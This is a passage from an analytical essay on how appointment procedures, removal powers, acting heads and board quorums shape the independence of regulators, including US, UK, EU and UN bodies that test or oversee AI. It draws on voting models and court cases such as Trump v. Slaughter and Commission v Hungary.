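The models let a proposer pick any point on the line, but in practice the proposer has to choose from people who qualify and want the job. Suppose the proposer and the approver both want a head at 6, but everyone with the required technical experience is between 1 and 4. They will appoint someone at 4 without any company having to influence either of them.

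AI regulators could easily face this problem, because people mostly get experience with the most capable models at the companies that build them.

A government can instead exclude former company employees, which also shrinks the pool of candidates. In 2024 the Biden administration gave a senior job at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Two years later the White House removed Collin Burns over his past at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had held several government research posts and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Excluding people like Burns reduces one conflict of interest, but the director chosen instead may find it harder to judge the quality of a company's own safety tests.

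Several modest requirements can together rule out nearly every candidate, so whoever writes them can have more influence over an appointment than the minister who makes it. Suppose 200 people have the skills to run a testing institute. If the government rules out the 150 who have worked for a frontier developer, 50 remain. If 30 of those can't get a security clearance, 20 remain. If only one in four of the 20 would accept a government salary, the minister has five people to choose from.

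A nominating committee narrows the field more openly. Under Missouri's system for choosing its senior judges, which other American states have copied, a commission sends the governor three names and the governor must pick one. If such a committee gave the proposer at 2 a list of candidates at 4, 6 and 7, the proposer would choose the candidate at 4. A committee that wanted a candidate at 6 could instead send names at 6, 7 and 8. The committee would then have made the decision, so an industry hoping to influence it would do better to seek seats on the committee than to lobby the governor.

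A shortlist has this effect only if the person making the nomination must choose from it. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for US Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, but the president can nominate someone else. The list may still make it embarrassing to nominate someone unqualified.

Informal screening can also influence who gets appointed. After Fall resigned, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISSI's acting head. Bennet writes that Raman had reportedly spent the previous weeks evaluating candidates for the permanent job. If he decides which names reach his superiors, he has some of a nominating committee's power, and he also keeps the acting job while the search lasts.

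If the post requires a security clearance, the officials who grant clearances can block a candidate whom everyone else supports. A head without a clearance will struggle to judge matters that depend on classified information, such as whether a foreign intelligence service is already using a model for cyberattacks. A candidate who is denied a clearance has little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. CAISI runs unclassified evaluations, so this is a smaller obstacle there than it would be at a body that worked mainly with intelligence agencies.

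Many American commissions also limit how many members may come from one party. *Partisan Balance with Bite* examines the common doubt that these limits work, since a president can appoint an ally registered with the other party. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee criticized presidents of both parties for not choosing genuine opponents for the seats their own party could not fill. Finding such allies presumably gets harder as the parties move apart, because fewer people registered with one party share the other's views.

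A custom can have some of the same effect, but only while the president and Senate choose to follow it. *An Assumed Tradition* (Barudi, 2024) describes how the NLRB has for decades had three members from the president's party and two from the opposition.

### Who chooses the people who oversee AI

At most of the public bodies set up specifically to test AI models or advise on them, no one outside has to approve appointments. CAISI began that way. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She also chose the people immediately below Kelly, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. When one official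 picks both the director and the deputies, the deputies are less likely to act as a check on the director.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it inside one of its departments. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn the office about dangerous models. The Commission selects the panel's members, but the Act requires them to have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers.

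The United Nations General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution in August 2025. The panel summarises research and has no power over companies.

| Body | Who proposes | Who approves | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (director) | The Commerce Secretary named the first | Nobody outside the administration | None fixed |
| UK AI Security Institute (leadership) | The technology department | Nobody outside government | None fixed by statute |
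| EU AI Office (head) | The European Commission | Nobody outside the Commission | None fixed by the founding decision |
| EU scientific panel (members) | The European Commission, from applicants | Nobody outside the Commission | Two years, renewable |
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | The UN Secretary-General, after an open call | The General Assembly | Three years |

Only the UN panel has a separate approver, and it most closely resembles Romer and Rosenthal's referendum. Governments vote on a list of 40 names that somebody else drew up. A government that dislikes two of the names may well accept the list if the alternative is no panel, or reject it if it wants no panel.

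When the model is applied to the other bodies, a proposer at 2 gets a head at 2, provided a suitable person is available. The EU panel's rules on expertise and independence may therefore restrain the Commission more than any vote does, although the Commission also judges who meets those rules.

More than one person can have a say in an appointment even when nobody has to formally approve it. The White House forced Burns out of CAISSI within days, so in practice the Commerce Secretary needs a director whom the White House will tolerate. Unlike a Senate vote, this approval happens in private and can come after the appointment.

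Presidents can also create a body whose leaders need no confirmation. In October 2026 Trump named four officials, Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, to lead his Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority. This limits what it can order companies to do, but it also means Congress had no statute in which to require a vote on its leaders. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the president announced the force a week after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies. The meeting shows that the companies had access to him, but not that they influenced his choice of leaders.

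### What the 2026 election changes

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of the US Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majority at 56 to 44 or better, starting in January. Until then the outgoing Republican majority can still confirm Trump's nominees. Any nomination still pending when the old Congress ends goes back to the president, who would have to resubmit it to the new Senate. Michael LoSapio's nomination to lead CISA, the cybersecurity agency, is subject to the same deadline.

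Confirmation takes a simple majority, and the vice president breaks ties. With 44 Republicans, a nominee who has their full support will need at least six Democrats. The approver in the model, previously a Republican, is now one of the more conservative Democrats. This may understate the change, because the majority leader and the committee chairs can keep a nominee from reaching a vote.

Suppose the election moves the pivotal senator from 3 to 7 on the line, with the president at 2. This assumes that Democrats want stricter oversight, which fits the investigations of AI companies that many of them have promised. If a refusal leaves someone at 5 in the post, the old Senate would have accepted candidates from 1 to 5, and the president would have chosen a 2. The new Senate accepts only candidates from 5 to 9, so he chooses a 5. But if he can install an acting head at 2, a refusal leaves the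 agency at 2, and the election doesn't change who runs it. The new majority will have the most influence over posts that the president can't fill temporarily with someone he likes, such as seats on many commissions.

The director of CAISSI doesn't need Senate confirmation, so the new Senate has no vote on who gets the job. The nearest post it votes on is director of NIST, which Raman holds, and it would vote on that only if he left. Congress can still hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to the centre's budget, any of which might make the administration choose more carefully.

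Congress could also write an appointment procedure into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making the centre a permanent unit of NIST by statute, according to MeriTalk. Congress would have to add a separate requirement that the Senate confirm the director. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Democrats have neither, with about 56 seats in the Senate and 259 of 435 in the House, so they would need Republican votes to gain a say over the director, and probably the president's signature as well.

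## Removal: how the power to dismiss controls an official in office

Even if Congress gained a say over who becomes director of the AI testing centre, someone else could still decide how long the director stays. Officials have to keep in mind whoever can dismiss them, and that can change what they do even if no dismissal ever happens.

### How a threat works when nobody carries it out

Suppose the director of a testing body has to decide whether to publish a finding that the president would rather keep quiet. Let *v* be the value she places on following her own judgement, *L* the loss she would suffer if she were out of a job, and *p* the chance that defying the president leads to her dismissal. She gives way when

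*v* < *pL*

With *v* = 3 and *L* = 10, if *p* is 0.5, the expected loss from defiance is 5, so she withholds the finding. If *p* is 0.1, the expected loss is 1, so she publishes. Her decision changes at *p* = 0.3, where the expected loss equals *v*.

When she withholds the finding, the president gets what he wants without dismissing anyone. Counting dismissals is therefore a poor way to measure this kind of control, because an agency where the threat works perfectly will have no more dismissals than one the president leaves alone.

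The value of *v* changes from one decision to the next. Even at *p* = 0.5, she would publish a finding that mattered enough to her, such as one with *v* = 6. But at *p* = 0.2, she would give way on something with *v* = 1, such as the wording of a summary. A moderate threat therefore mostly affects decisions that look minor, which outsiders are least likely to notice.

*L* includes her salary, her reputation and the years she has left in the post. Legislatures often give regulators long terms to make them independent, but a long term protects an official only if she is also hard to dismiss, because the extra years give her more to lose. If they raise *L* from 10 to 20, she gives way at *p* = 0.2, where she would have resisted before.

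Removal law affects *p*, which depends on how likely the president is to try to dismiss her and how likely the dismissal is to hold. Suppose there is an even chance that he tries. If he needs no reason, the dismissal holds and *p* is 0.5. If he needs a good reason, and she has a four-in-five chance of persuading a court that he lacks one, *p* is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. She publishes only if the law protects her, though the president is equally angry with her in both cases. He would probably also try less often if he expected to lose.

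Custom can also lower *p*. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the laws governing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Election Commission contain no formal protection from dismissal, yet this had generally not prevented the agencies from being independent.

Dismissals at one agency can raise *p* at others. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with for-cause protection since his second term began. A director whose estimate of her own risk rises from 0.1 to 0.4 will start to comply, although nobody has threatened her.

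The inequality treats dismissal only as a loss, but some officials would gain a reputation for courage, and others have a better-paid job waiting. If a company has promised to hire the director, she has less to fear from the president but a new reason to please the company.

### What US law allowed before 2026

The US Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed, but impeachment is the only way it provides to remove them. The Supreme Court has therefore had to decide whether Congress can limit the president's power to dismiss them.

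| Case | Official | Limit on dismissal | What the Court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myers* (1926) | Postmaster | The Senate had to consent | Struck the limit down |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | Federal Trade Commissioner | Listed causes only | Upheld it |
| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | Independent counsel investigating senior officials | Good cause | Upheld it |
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of the board overseeing company auditors | Two layers of for-cause protection | Struck it down |
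| *Seila Law* (2020) | Sole director of the consumer finance agency | Listed causes only | Struck it down |
| *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) | Sole director of the housing finance agency | For cause | Struck it down |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | Federal Trade Commissioner | Listed causes only | Struck it down |

*Myers* arose after President Woodrow Wilson fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that because a president can't execute the laws alone, he must be able to choose his subordinates and dismiss those he can no longer take responsibility for.

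Nine years later the Court ruled the other way in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, describing the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial and holding that it exercised no part of the president's executive power. They also recognised the effect that the inequality describes, writing that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will.

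Humphrey was an awkward example of an independent expert. In Gorsuch's account, his main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, perhaps helped by close connections to timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. As a commissioner he publicly called the agency an "instrument of oppression". This doesn't prove that the timber companies got him the job, but it shows a weakness of for-cause protection. If an industry has influenced an appointment, the rule that protects regulators from political bullying also prevents politicians from replacing a captured one.

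Humphrey died during the dispute, and his executor sued for his back pay. The suit succeeded, but too late to restore Humphrey to office. When a court awards only money, the official loses less, but the president still gets rid of the official.

In *Morrison*, the Court asked whether the limit on dismissal stopped the president from doing his own job, and decided that protecting an independent counsel did not. It had previously focused on whether an official's work was legislative, judicial or executive.

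From 2010 the Court became stricter about limits on the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the SEC could dismiss members of the audit board only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. The Court objected to this double protection. In *Seila Law* it objected to protecting a director who ran an agency alone, though the main opinion suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the agency into a commission.

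Ballotpedia groups *Collins* with *Seila Law* as decisions that narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* without overturning it. In *Collins* the Court also refused to make the validity of removal protections depend on how powerful the agency was. Congress therefore couldn't have justified protecting the sole director of a new AI regulator from dismissal by arguing that the agency was small.

### The argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

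When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the previous one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. In March he fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of neglect or misconduct, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

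The firings show how a president can shift a board without waiting for a term to end or asking the Senate to confirm anyone. On the earlier board with members at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, dismissing the members at 7 and 9 moves the median from 5 to 3.

A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put the order on hold while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

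Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority's argument on accountability. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Officials who carry out the law use that power on his behalf, so they must answer to him, as he answers to the voters. If he can't dismiss them, people can't tell whom to blame when an agency performs badly. Roberts quoted James Madison, who called this arrangement a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest official through the president to the public.

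The majority therefore didn't dispute that officials who can lose their jobs at any time tend to obey, and it treated their obedience as the purpose of the rule. It also doubted that protected agencies were ever really independent, because an agency that the president can't control will be more responsive to Congress. In support, Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the three dissenters.

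Roberts relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress was creating the government's departments. A draft bill said the president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs. The House deleted those words because they might suggest that Congress was giving the president a power he already had. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the House had discussed only whether the president could dismiss officials without an express grant from Congress, not whether Congress could limit dismissals. Roberts thought the two questions were the same, because Congress can't take away a power that comes from the Constitution.

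Sotomayor also noted that Alexander Hamilton, while campaigning for the Constitution, had written that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts answered that scholars disagree about whether "displace" meant remove or replace, and that Hamilton later took the president's side.

Sotomayor agreed that accountability is valuable but denied that it is the Constitution's only principle. Governments also need continuity and impartiality, and an official who fears dismissal may offer flattery instead of honest work. She argued that the president already had plenty of influence over the FTC because he could choose its chair, use the budget process and dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. The commission's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations.

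That last point weakens Roberts's claim that for-cause protection leaves voters without influence. It also means that the commission was less independent under for-cause protection than defenders of the rule sometimes suggest. The rule mostly protected the minority party's commissioners, who could publicly disagree with the chair and keep their seats.

The compliance inequality reveals a problem with Roberts's argument. If the president controls an agency through fear of dismissal, he may never give an order, and voters will see nothing to judge. Roberts could reply that at-will removal makes the president responsible for everything an agency does, whether or not he intervened. That reply works for decisions the public knows about, but works badly for a test that an agency never ran or a report it never published.

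The dissent and Gorsuch, who supported the ruling, also worried that Congress may have given these agencies broad powers because it believed presidents couldn't fully control them. Congress granted those powers by simple majority, but a president who now holds them can veto a bill to take them back. Gorsuch warned that presidents could now use several agencies together against a business they disliked, with one agency outlawing a longstanding practice while another brought a case.

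### Why the Federal Reserve came out differently

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court majority that also included Roberts stopped the president from removing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. No president had tried to fire one before in the bank's 111-year history.

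In August 2025 the director of the housing finance agency publicly accused Cook of mortgage fraud. She denies it, according to PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). Trump demanded her resignation and then announced that he was firing her. The director held the post at issue in *Collins*, so Trump could dismiss him at will. An official without protection from dismissal at will therefore supplied the reason for removing one who had it, though this doesn't show that Trump asked for the accusation.

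The administration argued that courts couldn't review what the president considered a cause, and that almost any cause would suffice even if they could. Roberts replied that this would turn for-cause protection into at-will removal. He wanted a "substantial threshold" that depended on how serious the misconduct was and whether it related to the governor's duties. Otherwise any misstep, however old, could become a pretext for removing a governor, and knowing this would weigh on her "as [s]he decided what to say and how to vote". This is the same effect that the compliance inequality describes, but Roberts considered it a danger.

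Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC mainly by history. The first Congresses feared political manipulation of money, so they created national banks whose directors the president didn't control. Roberts placed the Federal Reserve, but not the FTC, in that tradition.

Sotomayor, who voted with him on Cook, agreed that the founders wanted some work kept away from politics, but she couldn't see why monetary policy should be the only example. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks and can seek fines of up to $1 million a day, which looks a lot like what other regulators do. Her objection is logically strong, but the majority's test is historical, and the founders left no comparable institution for product safety, let alone for AI.

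The decision also protects the Federal Reserve less than its outcome might suggest. The vote was five to four, and the case concerned only whether Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority ruled on procedural grounds, because the president hadn't explained his evidence or given her a deadline and a way to respond. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the justices didn't fully define "cause", so Trump could try again.

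Procedure can still affect *p*. A hearing gives an official time, forces the president to state a reason that others can check, and gives a court something to review. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the statute mentions neither notice nor a hearing (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The majority inferred both requirements from older decisions about officials with fixed terms. Cook kept her seat throughout the litigation, while Slaughter lost hers before the final ruling.

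### What the ruling means for AI regulators

The first effects for AI are at the FTC. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The president can now dismiss at will the commissioners who would vote on a lawsuit or settlement. When the Court ruled, only two of the commission's five seats were filled.

In a 2026 client note, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the law firm Gibson Dunn expects the White House to have more direct influence over the FTC's consumer-protection priorities, and policy to swing more between administrations. Under that influence, a commissioner might drop a sound case against an AI developer the president favours, which would help that developer, or pursue a weak case against one he dislikes, which might please its competitors. The existence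 of an investigation doesn't show that the White House requested it or has tried to steer it.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) says it "almost certainly" reaches other commissions, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The majority described three activities as executive work: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing them in federal court. A new AI commission would probably do at least one of these.

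| Possible AI oversight body | Could Congress protect its leaders from at-will removal? |
|---|---|
| Federal commission that licenses models, writes binding rules or sues developers | Almost certainly not |
| Federal agency with the same powers and a single director | No, since *Seila Law* |
| Testing centre inside a department, with a director chosen by the department's head | Unsettled |
| Federal board that only investigates AI accidents and publishes reports | Unsettled |
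| Specialised federal court for disputes about AI rules | Unsettled |
| State AI regulator | The ruling doesn't apply, because it concerns the president's powers |

The Court accepted that some bodies may lack executive power, referring to an older decision that treated purely investigative and informative work as help for Congress. An AI accident board with no power to punish anyone might be such a body. But Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies the ruling could affect. If she is right, a similar board for AI would be vulnerable too.

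A testing centre raises a different problem because its director may be an "inferior officer", whom a department head can appoint without a Senate vote. The Court has twice let Congress limit the dismissal of such officers, though the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question. Even before *Slaughter*, the justices had described this exception to the president's removal power as covering officers with "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". A director who manages staff and decides which models to test seems to have administrative authority, and so to fall outside the exception. The issue is still hypothetical for CAISSI because no statute protects its director. The White House forced one out in April 2026, two months before *Slaughter*.

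Career staff could also lose their protection against dismissal. The majority didn't say whether its reasoning extends to the civil service, and the government's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that it might. Gorsuch also mentioned a 2026 rule that removes the usual protection from tens of thousands of additional posts. If such a rule covered the people who run AI tests, the president could influence their findings directly, and a director who wanted to resist would have less support from staff.

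Congress almost certainly can't create a powerful federal AI regulator and also stop the president from dismissing its leaders over policy. It can still use other tools, such as requiring a set number of members to agree before an agency acts. Legislators deciding how much authority to give a regulator will have to consider how it would act under a president they distrust.

### A shortened term in Hungary

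European Union law has gone in the opposite direction for data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law against companies and governments. These bodies already oversee some AI. In 2023, Italy's authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month.

In 2008 Hungary's parliament chose András Jóri as data protection commissioner for six years. The country then adopted a new constitution and replaced his office with a new authority under a different head. Jóri's term ended on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. Nobody had found him guilty of misconduct, and the government said it was reorganising the institution.

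EU law required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". In April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Hungary* that a government breaks this rule if it makes a supervisor leave early without following the safeguards that national law had set for ending the term. The court reasoned that if governments could do so, supervisors would face the threat of early removal throughout their terms, which might lead them into "prior compliance" with politicians.

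Like Roberts in *Cook*, the EU judges were worried about what a supervisor would do while still in office. They didn't have to find that Jóri had ever given in to pressure. Hungary could still reorganise its data protection office, but it had to respect his term. Otherwise, any government could abolish a regulator's post, create a similar one and appoint somebody else.

The judgment came less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended, and it didn't put him back in office. Hungary had argued that restoring him would mean removing his successor early, which would repeat the original wrong. A government could still have replaced its supervisor if it was willing to lose in court a few years later. The ruling mattered more to other supervisors, who could expect the Commission to defend them.

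EU law now lets governments dismiss members of data protection authorities only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The AI Act requires national AI authorities to act independently and without bias, but it doesn't use data protection law's phrase "complete independence" or include the same detailed rules on dismissal. Judges might read similar protection into it. The EU AI Office has a weaker claim to such protection because it is part of the Commission and its head is a Commission official.

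### The removal of José Bustani

The case of José Bustani suggests that having many governments above an international organisation does not always protect its head from a single government that pays much of the budget.

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects countries for compliance with the treaty banning those weapons. Its members unanimously gave him a second four-year term in 2000, a year before the first ended. By early 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 per cent of the budget, wanted him removed. American officials accused him of poor management and of starting initiatives without consulting members. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

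The United States first asked him to resign, and he refused. It then asked the organisation's executive council for a vote of no confidence in him, but failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed. With the organisation short of money and American funding in doubt, it called a special conference of all the members. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions didn't count, the 48 were well over two-thirds of the votes cast, although they were only about a third of the organisation's roughly 145 members.

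The United States had only one vote, and 47 other governments voted with it. Some may have had doubts about Bustani's management, and others may have cared more about relations with Washington than about the budget, so the vote doesn't prove that money alone removed him. But it does show how a large funder can make it unattractive for other members to keep an official it opposes. They could keep the director-general and risk losing a fifth of the budget, or dismiss him and keep the organisation running. A future international AI agency would face the same risk if one or two governments supplied most of its money, computing power or access to models.

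Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In 2003 it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, because an international official can't be independent if governments can end the appointment for political reasons. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. By then an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had held Bustani's old post for a year.

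## Vacancies, acting heads and boards without a quorum

Bustani's organisation had a new director-general within about three months. An appointing authority can instead leave a post empty or install an acting head, which sometimes gives it more control than a nomination would.

### What an acting head does to the Senate's vote

In the nomination model, suppose the Senate wants an agency head at 6 on the lax-to-strict scale, and a rejection would leave someone at 5 in charge. A president who wants a head at 2 has to settle for a 5. But if the president installs an acting head at 2 before nominating anyone, a rejection leaves the agency at 2, so the Senate will accept any nominee from 2 to 10. The president can then nominate someone at 2, or nominate nobody and keep the acting head. Either way, someone at 2 runs the agency, and the Senate's vote no longer constrains the choice.

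Leaving the post empty works differently, because an agency with no head tends to do less. Suppose an empty post has the same effect as a head at 1. A president at 2 loses little from a vacancy, but a president at 8 wants a stricter agency. If the Senate is at 3 and a rejection leaves the post empty, the Senate accepts only nominees from 1 to 5, so the president at 8 nominates a 5. With an acting head at 8, that president gets the agency they want without the Senate's approval. Presidents who want an agency to do more should therefore prefer acting heads, while those who want it to do less can leave the post empty.

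An acting head may be less effective than a confirmed one, which these examples don't take into account. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, give reasons to think so. Career staff are reluctant to put much work into a plan if they expect its author to leave soon, and members of Congress would rather give money to an agency whose leader will be there to spend it. Acting agency heads in Trump's first term served 10 or 11 months on average, about half as long as confirmed ones.

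If an acting head at 2 can move the agency only to 4, the agency stays at 4 when the Senate rejects a nominee. The Senate, at 6, then accepts any nominee from 4 to 8, so the president can do no better than 4. The dissertation *Strategy and Consequences of the “Broken” Appointments Process* has mixed evidence on whether acting heads are limited in this way. It reports that presidents can control agencies through acting officials from outside the normal line of succession, but also that agencies without confirmed leaders respond less to a new administration.

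### The US Vacancies Act

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits the use of acting heads. It covers posts in executive agencies that the president fills with the Senate's consent, but not seats on the boards that run independent agencies. An empty board seat therefore stays empty, because nobody can fill it as an acting commissioner under the Act.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act applies when an official dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable" to do the job. It doesn't mention dismissal, and lawyers disagree about whether a fired official counts as unable to serve. If a fired official doesn't count, a president who fires an agency head can't use the Act to choose the acting replacement.

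By default, the official's "first assistant", usually the deputy, takes over. The president can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for a different post, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days. The Senate confirms people for more than 1,300 posts, so the president has plenty of candidates. A nominee for the permanent job generally can't do it on an acting basis at the same time, although some first assistants can.

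An acting head can normally serve for 210 days. A new president gets another 90 days for posts vacant at the start of the term, and the limit is suspended while the Senate considers a nominee.

| Stage of the vacancy | How long an acting head may serve |
|---|---|
| From a new president's inauguration until a first nomination | 300 days |
| While the Senate considers the first nominee | No limit |
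| After the first nomination fails | 210 days |
| While the Senate considers the second nominee | No limit |
| After the second nomination fails | 210 days |

The fixed periods add up to 720 days. If each nomination is also pending in the Senate for 200 days, acting heads can run the agency for 1,120 days, about three-quarters of a presidential term. The president has to make two nominations to get this much time, but the Senate doesn't have to confirm either nominee.

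When an acting head's time runs out, the post is supposed to stay empty. Only the head of the wider agency or department may then carry out duties that the law assigns exclusively to that post, and the same action by anyone else has no legal force. But most duties aren't exclusive, so an official can delegate them to a subordinate, who can perform them indefinitely without the title of acting head.

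Enforcement is also weak. As Kinane notes, an acting head who stays past the legal time limit faces no automatic penalty beyond a letter from Congress's audit office reporting the violation. Someone harmed by one of the official's decisions can sue, so a company can challenge a fine or a new rule. It is much harder to challenge an acting head's failure to open an investigation.

Congress wrote the Act's time limits to stop presidents from bypassing Senate confirmation, so the Act doesn't cover posts that don't require it. The vacant directorship of CAISSI is one of these posts, so the 210-day limit doesn't apply and an acting director can stay for as long as the administration likes.

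### When a board can't decide

A five-member board with a quorum of three can still act after two members leave, but not after a third does. If the members' terms end one at a time, a year apart, a president who nominates nobody has to wait until the third year for the board to stop. Members who may stay on after their terms end can delay this further. A president who can dismiss members at will can stop the board in a day. In July 2026 Trump removed all the members of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that helps states run elections, as Blacksberg (2026) describes in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*

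Stopping a board from acting helps those who prefer the status quo, but who benefits depends on what happens to unfinished cases. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, and regained it almost a year later. According to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), regional offices kept investigating some complaints and holding union elections during that time, but the board couldn't issue final decisions. An employer who had lost before one of the board's judges could therefore delay a final decision by appealing to the board.

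The board had tried to avoid this problem before. From 2008 to 2010, its only two members decided nearly 600 cases using powers that a larger board had delegated to them. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members couldn't exercise those powers. Delegating work to staff is safer. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that the board, in its first published decision after regaining a quorum, said its regional directors could keep using their delegated authority if it lost its quorum again.

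The president also decides when a board without a quorum resumes work, and with which new members. The labour board could not decide anything until two of Trump's nominees joined in January 2026, forming a Republican majority of two to one.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy. Congress created it in 2004 inside the Executive Office of the President. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in response. Congress then made the board an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from one party, and kept the quorum at three. It gave members six-year terms and deleted a clause that had let the president dismiss them at will, but it didn't add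 a rule against dismissal.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The official gave no reason. By the end of the month all three had gone, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out this history in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

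The chair's extended term was due to end on 29 January anyway. If Trump had waited for her to leave, the other two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, would still have formed a quorum with Williams. The board lost its quorum because he dismissed them. This doesn't prove that he wanted to stop the board's work, since he may only have wanted the Democrats gone. But he could have avoided the problem by quickly nominating replacements.

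LeBlanc and Felten sued. They had been working on a report about Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The law was due to expire in April 2026, and they argued that without them the board was very unlikely to finish the report before Congress voted on renewal. The government replied that a board without a quorum could continue existing projects and publish reports by its staff.

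The staff did publish a report in time. It described a fall in FBI searches of the data for information about Americans, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) argued that the staff's conclusions made a strong case for renewal. But the board's members had split three to two over its previous report on the subject, in 2023. The three Democrats wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and the two Republicans disagreed. The staff may well have been right in 2026 that the FBI had improved, but the three Democrats, the members most likely to question the staff's conclusions, were no longer on the board.

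In May 2025 Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because the board's structure and purpose implied that Congress meant to protect its members. He ordered the board to reinstate LeBlanc and Felten. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling during the appeal (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal judges thought the government would probably win because the statute didn't clearly limit the president's power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*.

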